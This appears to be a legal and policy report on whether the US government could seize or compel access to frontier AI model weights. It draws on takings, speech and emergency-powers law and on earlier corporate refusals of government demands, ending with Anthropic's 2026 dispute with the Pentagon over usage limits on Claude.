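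Model weights are probably trade secrets, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets. Monsanto had submitted safety data on its pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency, and federal law let the agency use the data when it considered competitors' applications. The Court held that this could be a taking for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute guaranteed secrecy, but not for earlier or later data, when Monsanto had no such guarantee. A developer that submits a model to the government for testing should therefore first get a written guarantee of secrecy.

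The justices also held that the trial judge had been wrong to block the agency's use of the data, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. If a law authorises officials to take a developer's weights, the Fifth Amendment will therefore probably not stop them.

How much the government would owe is unclear. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) points out that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection AI companies have for their weights, because a mathematical process produces the weights and copyright requires a human author. He also finds that few cases deal with takings of trade secrets, and that the judges in them disagreed about which test to apply even when they reached the same result. One test is whether the government has destroyed all the property's economic value. Under the other, judges weigh the loss of value, the owner's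 reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

If an agency took a copy and kept it secret, the government would argue that the loss was small because the developer could still sell access to its own copy. The developer would reply that it had lost the right to exclude others, which Environmental Law Reporter's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* describes as essential to property in a trade secret. If the agency's copy leaked to the public, the trade secret would be gone and the government could owe hundreds of billions of dollars. The Treasury pays such judgments from a permanent fund, so a president would not need Congress to approve the money first.

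### Punishment for speech

Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a county in Kansas and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government contracts in retaliation for their speech. The contractor must show that his speech on a public matter was a substantial reason for the decision. The government can still win if it would have ended the contract anyway, or if its legitimate interests as a customer outweigh the value of the speech. The Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

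The government may lawfully refuse a supplier's terms. Even the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, concedes that the government may decline to contract with companies that cannot fulfil its terms. A usage policy is a harder case because it is both a term of sale and an expression of opinion about, say, autonomous weapons. The government will say that it objected only to the term, so a judge has to work out the real motive, often from what officials wrote at the time. A penalty that goes far beyond cancelling the contract is evidence that the government meant to punish the opinion.

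The law also limits the conditions that the government can attach to its money. Congress once required groups that received federal funds to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement for American groups because it reached beyond the programme the government was funding. By analogy, the Pentagon can specify what the model it buys must do, but it probably can't require the developer to endorse autonomous weapons or stop criticising them.

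A retaliation claim can produce quick results. On 6 March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to cut ties with the law firm Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and to review contracts with its clients. A judge blocked parts of the order six days later and struck it down on 2 May. Three other firms sued over similar orders and also won in the trial courts. Nine firms instead made deals with the president, promising almost $1 billion of free legal work in total. They evidently thought they could lose their clients even if they brought a lawsuit they were likely to win.

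Officials might also go after a developer's suppliers. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun lobby accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to drop it and offering leniency to one that did. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce others into punishing speech on their behalf. The same rule would cover an official who threatened a cloud company for hosting a developer whose chief executive had criticised the president. But the developer would need evidence of the threat. Later in 2024 the Court dismissed a case about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not connect their injuries to particular officials.

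The usual remedy in these cases is an injunction. The NRA sued in 2018, and in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages. Federal officials have even more protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people cannot sue them personally for damages under the Constitution for retaliating against speech.

### Whether a model is speech

A demand for weights or retraining would raise a different First Amendment question, which is whether a model is speech. In the 1990s, a mathematics student named Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required an export licence for such code. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech. It withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Other appeals courts have since agreed that code can be speech, but have allowed the government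 to regulate what a program does when it runs.

People write and read source code, but nobody writes model weights by hand or can read an idea directly from them. A developer that publishes its weights can say that it is communicating with other researchers, but that argument is weaker if it keeps them on its own servers. An order to give an agency a copy also would not make the developer say anything in public.

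Whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs is less certain. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies are expressing themselves when they choose which posts to promote or remove. A developer could argue that it makes similar choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests and answer others with care, so an order to retrain the model would force the developer to express someone else's values. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in *Moody* that leaving such choices to AI might weaken their connection to the people whose rights the Constitution protects. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. A developer that claims its model's outputs as its own speech could also expose itself to defamation suits.

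Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment may protect algorithms or outputs to some degree, but that this protection would not rule out regulation. The TikTok case supports their conclusion. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it raised free speech concerns, but unanimously upheld the law because Congress had given a national security reason that did not depend on what users said.

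### A hearing and a reason

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government from depriving anyone of property or liberty without *due process*, which usually means notice of the case against them and a chance to answer it. In September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. An appeals court ruled in July 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but the ruling did not give Ralls its wind farms. A developer in its position might spend almost two years winning the right to see the unclassified evidence, then receive the same order with a fuller explanation.

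Due process can also protect a company's reputation. In 1980, an appeals court held that officials had to tell a dairy company it was accused of dishonesty before denying it military contracts for that reason.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is often more useful. It lets a judge set aside an agency's action if the agency had no authority for it, skipped a required step or failed to give a reasonable explanation. The judge can also suspend the action while the case continues. The president is not an agency under the Act, so the company would sue the secretary who carried out his order. Since 2024, judges have also had to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, instead of deferring to any reasonable interpretation by the agency.

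The Act has other gaps besides the exemption for export controls. Claims that are really about money under a contract generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award damages but usually cannot order the government to continue the contract. An agency that loses because it explained its decision badly can often make the same decision again with a better explanation.

### Emergency powers after the tariff case

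President Trump declared national emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He argued that the Act's power to "regulate" imports included taxing them. The Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The Act lists nine things the president may do, but taxing is not among them, and no president had read the Act to include that power in almost 50 years.

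The ruling helps AI developers, though less than the result suggests. Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine. Three others thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to strike down the tariffs, and the three dissenters would have upheld them. The opinion also stresses that taxation belongs to Congress. An order to hand over a model is not a tax, and the Act does contain the verb "compel".

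The government would still have to show that a developer's weights are property with a foreign interest, as the Act requires. It might argue that the developer's foreign shareholders create that interest. But nearly all large American companies have foreign shareholders, so this reading would put almost all of them within the president's reach. Judges would want to know why Congress had restricted confiscation so tightly if it meant the Act to apply so broadly.

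The tariff case also shows how long a government can benefit from an unlawful order. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in May 2025 but paused their decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Importers can at least ask for refunds.

### An order to hand over the weights

Suppose the president orders a developer to deliver the weights of its best model to a military data centre within 48 hours, saying that national defence requires it. The company asks a court for a temporary restraining order the same evening.

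If the president cites no statute, the developer should win. The facts are close to those of *Youngstown*, and the harm is easy to explain, because no later judgment could erase the government's knowledge of what it had copied. The government would answer that the developer could sue for money. It made that argument in *Youngstown* in 1952, and Justice Black replied that the steel companies might not be able to recover any compensation for an unlawful seizure, and that the damage would be hard to measure. The developer's managers would also risk little personally by refusing, since ignoring a presidential order is a crime only if a statute makes it one.

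If the government issued the order under the Defense Production Act, the case would depend on whether Congress meant "materials" to include a secret the company has never sold. The developer might still get a restraining order while the judge considered this, but under the Act it could be prosecuted for refusing to comply with the government's order. The judge would also weigh the public interest, and officials would file sworn statements, some classified, about how delay would harm the armed forces.

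If Congress had passed a law expressly allowing the president to demand model weights, the developer would probably lose them. The order would fall into the first of Jackson's categories, and under *Monsanto* the developer would have to seek compensation afterward. The government might have to hold a hearing, but in an urgent case it could do so after taking the weights. A speech claim would be difficult unless the law singled out a developer for its opinions.

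The seizure of Richard Nixon's papers is a fair guide to how a government seizure of a developer's property might go. In 1974 Congress ordered the government to take custody of the former president's papers and tapes. The Supreme Court upheld the law three years later, even though the law named only him. In 1992 an appeals court decided that Nixon was entitled to compensation, and the government paid his estate $18 million in 2000.

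Declaring a national emergency gives the president no general power to take property. It only activates particular statutes that Congress wrote for emergencies. Truman proclaimed a national emergency in December 1950 and cited it in his order to seize the mills, but he still lost in court. The greater danger for the developer is that judges will be slower to intervene during a real crisis. Officials can also keep an emergency legally in force after the crisis has passed. In the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of emergencies under the 1977 Act remained in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis. Congress can end an emergency over the president's objection only by a two-thirds vote in both houses.

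### Copies, deference and secrecy

If a court ordered an agency to delete a model, the company could not be sure that no copy survived on another classified network, whereas everyone can see whether the government has returned a steel mill. Musser describes how engineers can use one model's answers to train a smaller model that imitates it. An agency that had the weights for a month could do this and then truthfully report that it had deleted the original.

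Judges are also reluctant to overrule the armed forces' judgments about danger. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training, and said that even a serious threat to whales would not outweigh the Navy's need for realistic exercises. This deference should apply to facts and predictions, not to whether Congress has granted a power, but the two are hard to separate when a statute lets the president act whenever he finds something "necessary". A developer that wins an injunction may still lose it quickly, because in 2025 the Supreme Court repeatedly let the administration's policies take effect while lawsuits against them continued.

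Secrecy makes an order harder to challenge. The government can withhold evidence as a state secret, and judges sometimes dismiss a case that cannot proceed without it. Someone who only suspects that an order exists may be unable to sue. In 2013, the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a foreign surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, argue in their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026) that the means of enforcing existing surveillance law are weak and open to abuse. For a developer, the worst case would be a secret demand to the cloud company that stores its weights. The cloud company could challenge the demand but might prefer not to, and the developer would never know about it.

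Any protection that exists only because Congress has not authorized the government's action disappears once Congress authorizes it. Truman reported the steel seizure to Congress, which did nothing. A Congress controlled by the president's party might pass a law authorizing a seizure within a week. Justice Jackson wrote that party loyalty often lets a president win politically what he cannot command under the Constitution.

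The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of each large AI company would violate the Fifth Amendment even if Congress enacted it. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, and courts seldom treat taxes as takings, so a violation is less certain than the blog suggests. But a tax that takes shares and votes from a few named companies looks more like taking property without paying for it than most taxes do.

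### If officials ignore the ruling

Truman gave back the steel mills on the day the Supreme Court ruled against him, and he tolerated the strike that followed, which lasted more than seven weeks. A judge facing a less cooperative administration can hold officials in contempt and fine or jail them. But the marshals who enforce court orders work for the Justice Department, and the president can pardon anyone convicted of criminal contempt.

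Judge James Boasberg tested these powers in March 2025, when he ordered the government to turn back planes carrying Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. The planes continued, and the men stayed in the prison for four months. Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt, but the government appealed and the inquiry stalled. The administration denied violating his order and argued that the men were no longer in American custody. An agency could similarly argue that it no longer controlled weights it had already passed to a contractor or an ally.

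A developer that still has its weights is in a better position, because officials defying a court would need someone to enter a data centre or persuade an employee to send the files. The agents, engineers and cloud company staff involved would know that a judge had ruled against the government, so they could not easily claim later to have acted in good faith. Some would probably refuse. Encryption that required several employees to approve any copy would give more people the chance to refuse.

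## How earlier companies responded to government demands

Companies often comply with official demands even when they have good grounds to refuse. Some American companies have refused, and their experience gives an AI developer some idea of what to expect. But the well-known cases are a biased sample, because companies that give in quietly seldom publicize it and outsiders can't count refusals that stay classified.

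### Montgomery Ward and the army

During the Second World War, the US government seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times, according to *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020). Most of these companies made war materials, but one, Montgomery Ward, sold clothes, tools and farm equipment by post and in 600 shops. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and President Roosevelt.

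Late in 1943, Sewell Avery, the chairman of Montgomery Ward, let the company's contract with its Chicago warehouse union run out. The National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labour disputes, ordered him to extend it for a month, and he refused. The workers went on strike in April 1944. When President Roosevelt told both sides to obey the board, the union went back to work but Avery still refused. On 25 April Roosevelt ordered his commerce secretary to seize the company's Chicago properties. Two days later soldiers carried Avery, who was nearly 70, out of the building in front of a press photographer.

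Open defiance of this kind was very rare. *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), a Seventh Circuit appeals court opinion on the dispute, notes that the board and its branches had handled about 362,000 cases by October 1944 and had referred only 31 to the president. Avery could risk defiance because his company depended little on government business. By the court's figures, it had about $1.5 million in war-related government contracts and $596 million in annual sales, so the contracts were equal to about a quarter of one per cent of sales.

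The seizure went badly for the government. About 60 per cent of Americans polled by Gallup called it a mistake, and Avery could still run most of the company by telephone. The government returned the company on 9 May, but Avery kept defying the board. In December, after a strike in Detroit, Roosevelt seized the company's operations in nine cities. In a statement published by The American Presidency Project, he condemned "strikes by employers against their Government".

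This time the government asked a court to confirm that the seizure was lawful. The trial judge ruled for the company but suspended the ruling during the appeal, so officials kept the property. The appeals court reversed him. The statute allowed the government to seize facilities for "manufacture, production, or mining", and Avery's lawyers said a shop did none of these. The judges borrowed a definition from an earlier labour law, under which "production" included handling and transporting goods. The government returned everything in October 1945, after the war ended, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

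Avery therefore never lost a final judgment, but the government held his property for almost ten months. The company later declined for a different reason. The American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018) explains that Avery expected a postwar slump and stopped expanding while his competitor Sears grew.

Two details of the case should worry AI developers. If judges could read "production" to include selling clothes by post, they might also read "materials" in the Defense Production Act to include model weights. The company had also filed 35,466 applications for scarce goods, saying it needed them for the war effort, and the attorney general used those applications against it. A developer gives the government similar evidence when it seeks permits for power stations by telling officials that its models are vital to national security.

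### Atomic energy becomes state property

The U.S. Congress put nuclear technology under state ownership less than a year after Hiroshima. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new civilian commission the exclusive owner of all plants that could produce enough fissionable material for a bomb, and of the material itself. It revoked patents useful solely for making such material or for atomic weapons. The owners were entitled to just compensation, but the commission set the amount. An owner who thought the amount too low got half of it and could sue for the rest.

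Business groups fought the patent rules and lost. Turchetti reports in *Slow Neutrons* that the American Bar Association and the manufacturers' lobby attacked the rules, and that the chairman of the House Patents Committee called them the end of the patent system. The business groups were in a weak position because the government had paid for the main plants during the war and owned them. A frontier AI developer has built its business with private money, so nationalising it would take far more from its owners.

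The physicist Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues held a patent on a process for slowing neutrons, which they considered essential to the atomic bomb. In October 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research, agreed with their business partner on a price of about $900,000. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then transferred such claims to the new Atomic Energy Commission, which did not issue rules for handling them until June 1948. The commission's lawyer denied that the process had been essential, and the inventors could hardly prove otherwise because the government's use of it was secret. In 1950 they sued for $10 million, but within weeks one of them, Bruno Pontecorvo, fled to the Soviet Union, which ruined their bargaining position. They settled for about $300,000 in 1953. AI developers who count on compensation for seized model weights could face the same difficulty, since they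 would have to value uses that the government would not describe.

The chemical company DuPont managed to stop producing plutonium for the government after the Second World War. It had built and run the Hanford plant in Washington state for a fee of one dollar, because its managers feared being accused of war profiteering. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the company asked to be replaced as soon as the war ended. The secretary of war made "a strong plea" for it to stay, but its president declined. General Electric took over the plant in September 1946, according to Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951), so the government kept Hanford and only had to change contractors. In 1950 DuPont agreed to build new reactors in South Carolina, but only after demanding full responsibility for them and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required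 the project.

Congress allowed private ownership of nuclear material ten years after it opened nuclear power to licensed companies, according to a note in the U.S. Code. By then other countries had the bomb, so the United States had lost the monopoly that the 1946 Act was meant to protect.

### Telephone records after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, asked American telephone companies for help without getting warrants. In May 2006, USA Today reported that the NSA had been collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. Verizon and BellSouth disputed parts of the report. Qwest, which served 14 mostly western states, had refused to take part. Its chief executive at the time, Joseph Nacchio, said through his lawyer that the agency had offered no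 warrant or other legal process, and that he had concluded handing over the records would be illegal.

Nacchio later claimed that the refusal had lost Qwest a large NSA contract. He was defending himself against insider trading charges at the time, so he had a strong reason to portray himself as a victim. The trial judge excluded most of the classified evidence, a jury convicted him in 2007, and he went to prison. No court decided whether the NSA had punished Qwest. When an agency awards a contract to another bidder, it is hard to tell whether it did so to punish the losing company, especially if the contract is secret.

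Customers filed more than 40 lawsuits against the companies that had reportedly cooperated. In July 2008 Congress granted those companies immunity, provided the government certified that it had given them written assurance that the surveillance was lawful and authorised by the president. A judge dismissed the main cases in 2009, and the appeals courts let the dismissals stand. The companies that had helped without a warrant paid no damages, and Qwest gained nothing from its caution. An AI developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that relying on a letter from the attorney general is safer than relying on their own reading of the statute.

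### Sealed orders to Yahoo and Lavabit

In 2007, Congress let the government demand the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that the demands violated its users' rights under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled for the government in 2008.

When Yahoo decided to appeal, the government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, according to The Week's *Yahoo was told to give user data to U.S. government*. ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government* adds that the fine was to double every week. It would have totaled $1.75 million after one week and about $7.2 billion after twelve, roughly Yahoo's entire revenue for 2008. Yahoo began to comply while its appeal continued, and it lost the appeal too. The fines in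 the Defense Production Act are trivial by comparison, but the threat to Yahoo shows what can happen once a court has ordered a company to obey and the government seeks contempt penalties.

Secrecy also let the government use Yahoo's defeat against companies that did not know about the case. ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine to get Yahoo to turn over* reports that officials, with the court's permission, showed documents from the case to other technology firms to persuade them to hand over data. Those firms could not have coordinated with Yahoo or learned from its lawyers during the case. The public learned the details in September 2014, when the court released about 1,500 pages. Common Dreams' *How US Govt Bullied Yahoo! over NSA Access to User Data* (2014) quotes Yahoo's general counsel as saying that even his own team still did not know parts of the record.

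Lavabit was a small encrypted email service in Texas, owned solely by Ladar Levison. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to monitor the account of Edward Snowden, who had just leaked details of the NSA's programmes. Levison resisted, and the government got a warrant for the encryption keys that protected the traffic of all his 400,000 or so users. He was forbidden to tell them. He offered to collect Snowden's data himself, but prosecutors did not trust him to. In August he handed over the keys printed on 11 pages in tiny type, which the FBI called illegible. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He did so after two days, then shut the company down.

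An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because Levison had not properly raised his objections before the trial judge. He had gone to an early hearing without a lawyer. Closing the service kept the FBI from using the keys on his customers' future messages, but it also destroyed his business. The managers of a frontier developer could not easily do the same, because they answer to investors and have promised to pay for years of computing power. If the government wanted the weights, closing the company after handing them over would also not stop the government from using them.

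### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015 a couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work phone, an iPhone that might erase its contents after ten wrong passcode guesses. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn off this protection. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work.

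Apple could respond openly because the government had requested the order in public. Tim Cook, its chief executive, published a letter to customers, and Google, Microsoft and other competitors filed briefs on Apple's side. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, so it could not argue that the cost was ruinous. Instead, it argued that Congress had never authorised such an order, and that making its engineers write code against their convictions would be compelled speech. However, in a Pew Research Center survey that month, 51 per cent of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38 per cent said it should not.

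On 29 February 2016, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn ruled that the All Writs Act did not allow the government to force Apple to help unlock a drug dealer's iPhone. The government was relying on the same Act in California to get Apple's help with the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone. On 21 March, the day before the hearing in that case, the Justice Department told the court that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. It withdrew its request a week later. In 2018, the department's inspector general found that FBI specialists had not tried every alternative before the government told the court it needed Apple's help.

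The FBI wanted Apple's engineers to write software that would remove a protection they had deliberately built, which makes the case the closest earlier parallel to an order to retrain a model. Apple avoided writing the software because the FBI found someone else who could get past the protection. The case ended without an appeals court ruling on whether the government could have forced Apple to comply. A developer that alone held the weights of a superior model could not expect to avoid an order for the same reason unless a competitor had a model nearly as good.

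### Google leaves Project Maven and comes back

In 2017 Google voluntarily accepted a Pentagon contract under Project Maven to help software identify objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of the contract in early 2018, and several thousand signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would let the contract expire the following year, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

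The contract was initially worth between $9 million and $15 million, according to reports, while Google's parent company took in $137 billion that year. Google lost more by staying out of later work. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

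After Google left Maven, Palantir and other companies took over the work, and the programme grew. In December 2022 Google joined Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in a cloud contract with the Pentagon worth up to $9 billion in total. In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and that July it won an AI contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its managers had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 they dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

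The employees' victory lasted only as long as management thought it worth keeping. A company's principles do not bind it if it can rewrite them, and they become harder to keep each time a competitor accepts military work. Google's employees had the most influence in 2018, when AI researchers were scarce and the company had hardly any defence revenue to lose.

### Law firms that sued and law firms that paid

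Law firms responded differently to the same threat in 2025, when President Trump issued executive orders against them. Four firms fought the orders in court, and nine made deals to escape them. The orders suspended lawyers' security clearances, restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The disclosure rule was the most dangerous part because it made clients choose between their lawyers and their government business. An administration could use similar measures against an AI developer it disliked, including asking contractors whether they use the developer's models.

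CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* explains that Trump targeted law firms for their past clients and employees. WilmerHale, for example, had employed Robert Mueller, who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. Several of the firms that sued told the courts the orders would effectively bankrupt them. Techdirt's *Judge To Trump* (2025) reported that at the first hearing, in March 2025, Judge Beryl Howell compared the president's conduct to that of the Queen of Hearts in *Alice in Wonderland*, who shouts "Off with their heads!"

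Paul Weiss, one of the richest law firms in New York, settled within a week of Trump's order against it. It promised tens of millions of dollars of free work for causes the White House supported, and Trump withdrew the order. Its chairman told colleagues that even winning in court would not have solved the problem, because clients would still have seen the firm as unwelcome in Washington. Many of the firms that settled earn much of their money from mergers and other deals that need official approval, so their clients had more to fear from an angry administration than clients who hire lawyers to sue it.

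Several of the firms that settled lost prominent lawyers, who left in protest, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*. The terms were also vague enough to allow broader requests later. In April 2025 Trump suggested that the firms could help him negotiate trade deals, though the announced agreements had mostly mentioned causes such as helping veterans. If an AI developer settles on similarly vague terms, officials may decide for themselves what those terms require.

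The government's appeals had not been decided by late June 2026, according to Law360's case log, *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. On 2 March, the Justice Department told the appeals court in Washington that it would drop them, but it reversed that decision less than 24 hours later. At the hearing on 14 May, its lawyer concentrated on security clearances. He told the judges that they could not review a president's decision to revoke one for any reason, even a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to the same log. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) describes the government as having made little progress. But if the judges accept only the argument about clearances, officials could still hurt any company whose staff need them, including AI developers that do classified work.

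### The cases compared

The table lists the companies that complied with the NSA and the law firms that settled as separate cases, because they faced much the same pressure as the companies and firms that refused.

| Case | Secret? | Law available to the government | Substitute supplier | Dependence on government revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery Ward, 1944–45 | No | Wartime seizure statute, of disputed scope | None for its own warehouses and shops | Very low | Two seizures; property returned after the war |
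| Nuclear patent owners, 1946–53 | Partly | New statute that clearly applied | None needed; the government could use the inventions | Varied | Lost their rights; slow and disputed compensation |
| DuPont, 1945–46 | Partly | None used | General Electric | Low after the war | Left Hanford; returned to nuclear work in 1950 |
| Qwest, 2001–02 | Yes | No order or warrant | Partial; other companies carried some of the same calls | Moderate; it wanted more secret contracts | Refusal held; alleged loss of a contract |
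| Telephone companies that helped the NSA | Yes | No warrant | Partial | Moderate | Immunity from lawsuits in 2008 |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Yes | Surveillance statute that clearly applied | None for its users' messages | Low | Lost twice and complied |
| Lavabit, 2013 | Yes | Monitoring order, then a warrant | None for its keys | None | Gave up the keys and closed |
| Apple, 2016 | No | General statute, of disputed scope | An outside firm that could unlock the phone | Low | Government withdrew |
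| Google, 2018 | Not after the first months | None used; the contract expired | Palantir and others | Very low | Left Maven; later returned to defence work |
| Law firms that sued, 2025 | No | None, according to four trial judges | Many other firms | Mostly indirect, through clients | Won in the trial courts; appeals undecided |
| Law firms that settled, 2025 | No | The same claimed powers | Many other firms | Indirect and often high | Avoided or ended the orders; promised nearly $1 billion of free work |

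The most consistent feature of the successful refusals is that the government's legal authority was weak. No company in the table defeated a demand that a statute clearly covered. A company does not always need publicity to refuse, since Qwest held out in secret, apparently because the NSA had no order to enforce. But publicity brought Apple allies and helped Google's employees organise. The effect of publicity alone is hard to judge because Yahoo and Lavabit faced both secrecy and strong surveillance laws.

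Companies could also refuse more easily when the government had another supplier. The government could replace DuPont and Google, and it found another way into the iPhone. No one else could provide what officials wanted from Yahoo and Lavabit, and the government pursued both until they gave in. Companies therefore tended to win when their refusal did little to stop the government.

The table provides less evidence about revenue. Hardly any of the companies that refused depended heavily on government contracts, which may mean that dependent companies rarely refuse, or that their refusals seldom become known. The law firms' experience suggests that indirect dependence matters too. A developer might sell almost nothing to the Pentagon and still be vulnerable if its largest customers or its cloud provider sell a great deal.

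None of these companies controlled a technology that officials believed could decide who rules. Atomic energy came closest, but no private company had a bomb that it could withhold from the government. The FBI could drop its case against Apple because it needed the contents of one phone, which it could open another way. A president who expected AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage would have much more reason to keep fighting after losing once in court, or to ask Congress for a new law.

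## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for all lawful purposes. Other companies could take over Google's work when it left Project Maven, but no other developer had a model ready to replace Claude on the military's classified networks. The government therefore had more reason to fight Anthropic's refusal than Google's withdrawal.

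The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin sets out the uncontested facts. Many of them come from sworn statements by Anthropic executives, which the government did not rebut, so the account may be more favorable to the company than one based on a trial would have been.

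### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, also began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

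Anthropic's usage policy gave the military more freedom than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. The Department had accepted these limits when it signed the agreement.

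In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. During these talks, the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the Department and its contractors use Claude for anything the law allows. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services, so any other developer selling to the Department would face the same demand.

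Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without supervision. He also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location data and collect public posts, then have a model combine them into a file on nearly everyone. Better models would strengthen this objection to surveillance, though they would weaken the one to autonomous weapons.

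The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who should set the limits on Claude's use. Under the Department's clause, Congress, the courts and the Department's lawyers would set them, and Anthropic would have no say over uses the law did not address.

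### Two threats and a deadline

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk* and stop it from working with any other agency or with the Department's partners. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it excludes the supplier from certain procurement. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

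Hegseth's two threats seem to contradict each other, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to keep using and the other that the military needed it. A military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and that dependence makes the distrust more serious. But an official who really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its model would be unlikely to order the company to supply more of it. The threats worked well together as a bargaining tactic, because Anthropic could not count on keeping its limits on Claude's use even if it gave up its government business.

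On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. He acknowledged that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced online that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Department of War and some others would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and forbade every company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He also told Anthropic to keep supplying the Department for up to six months.

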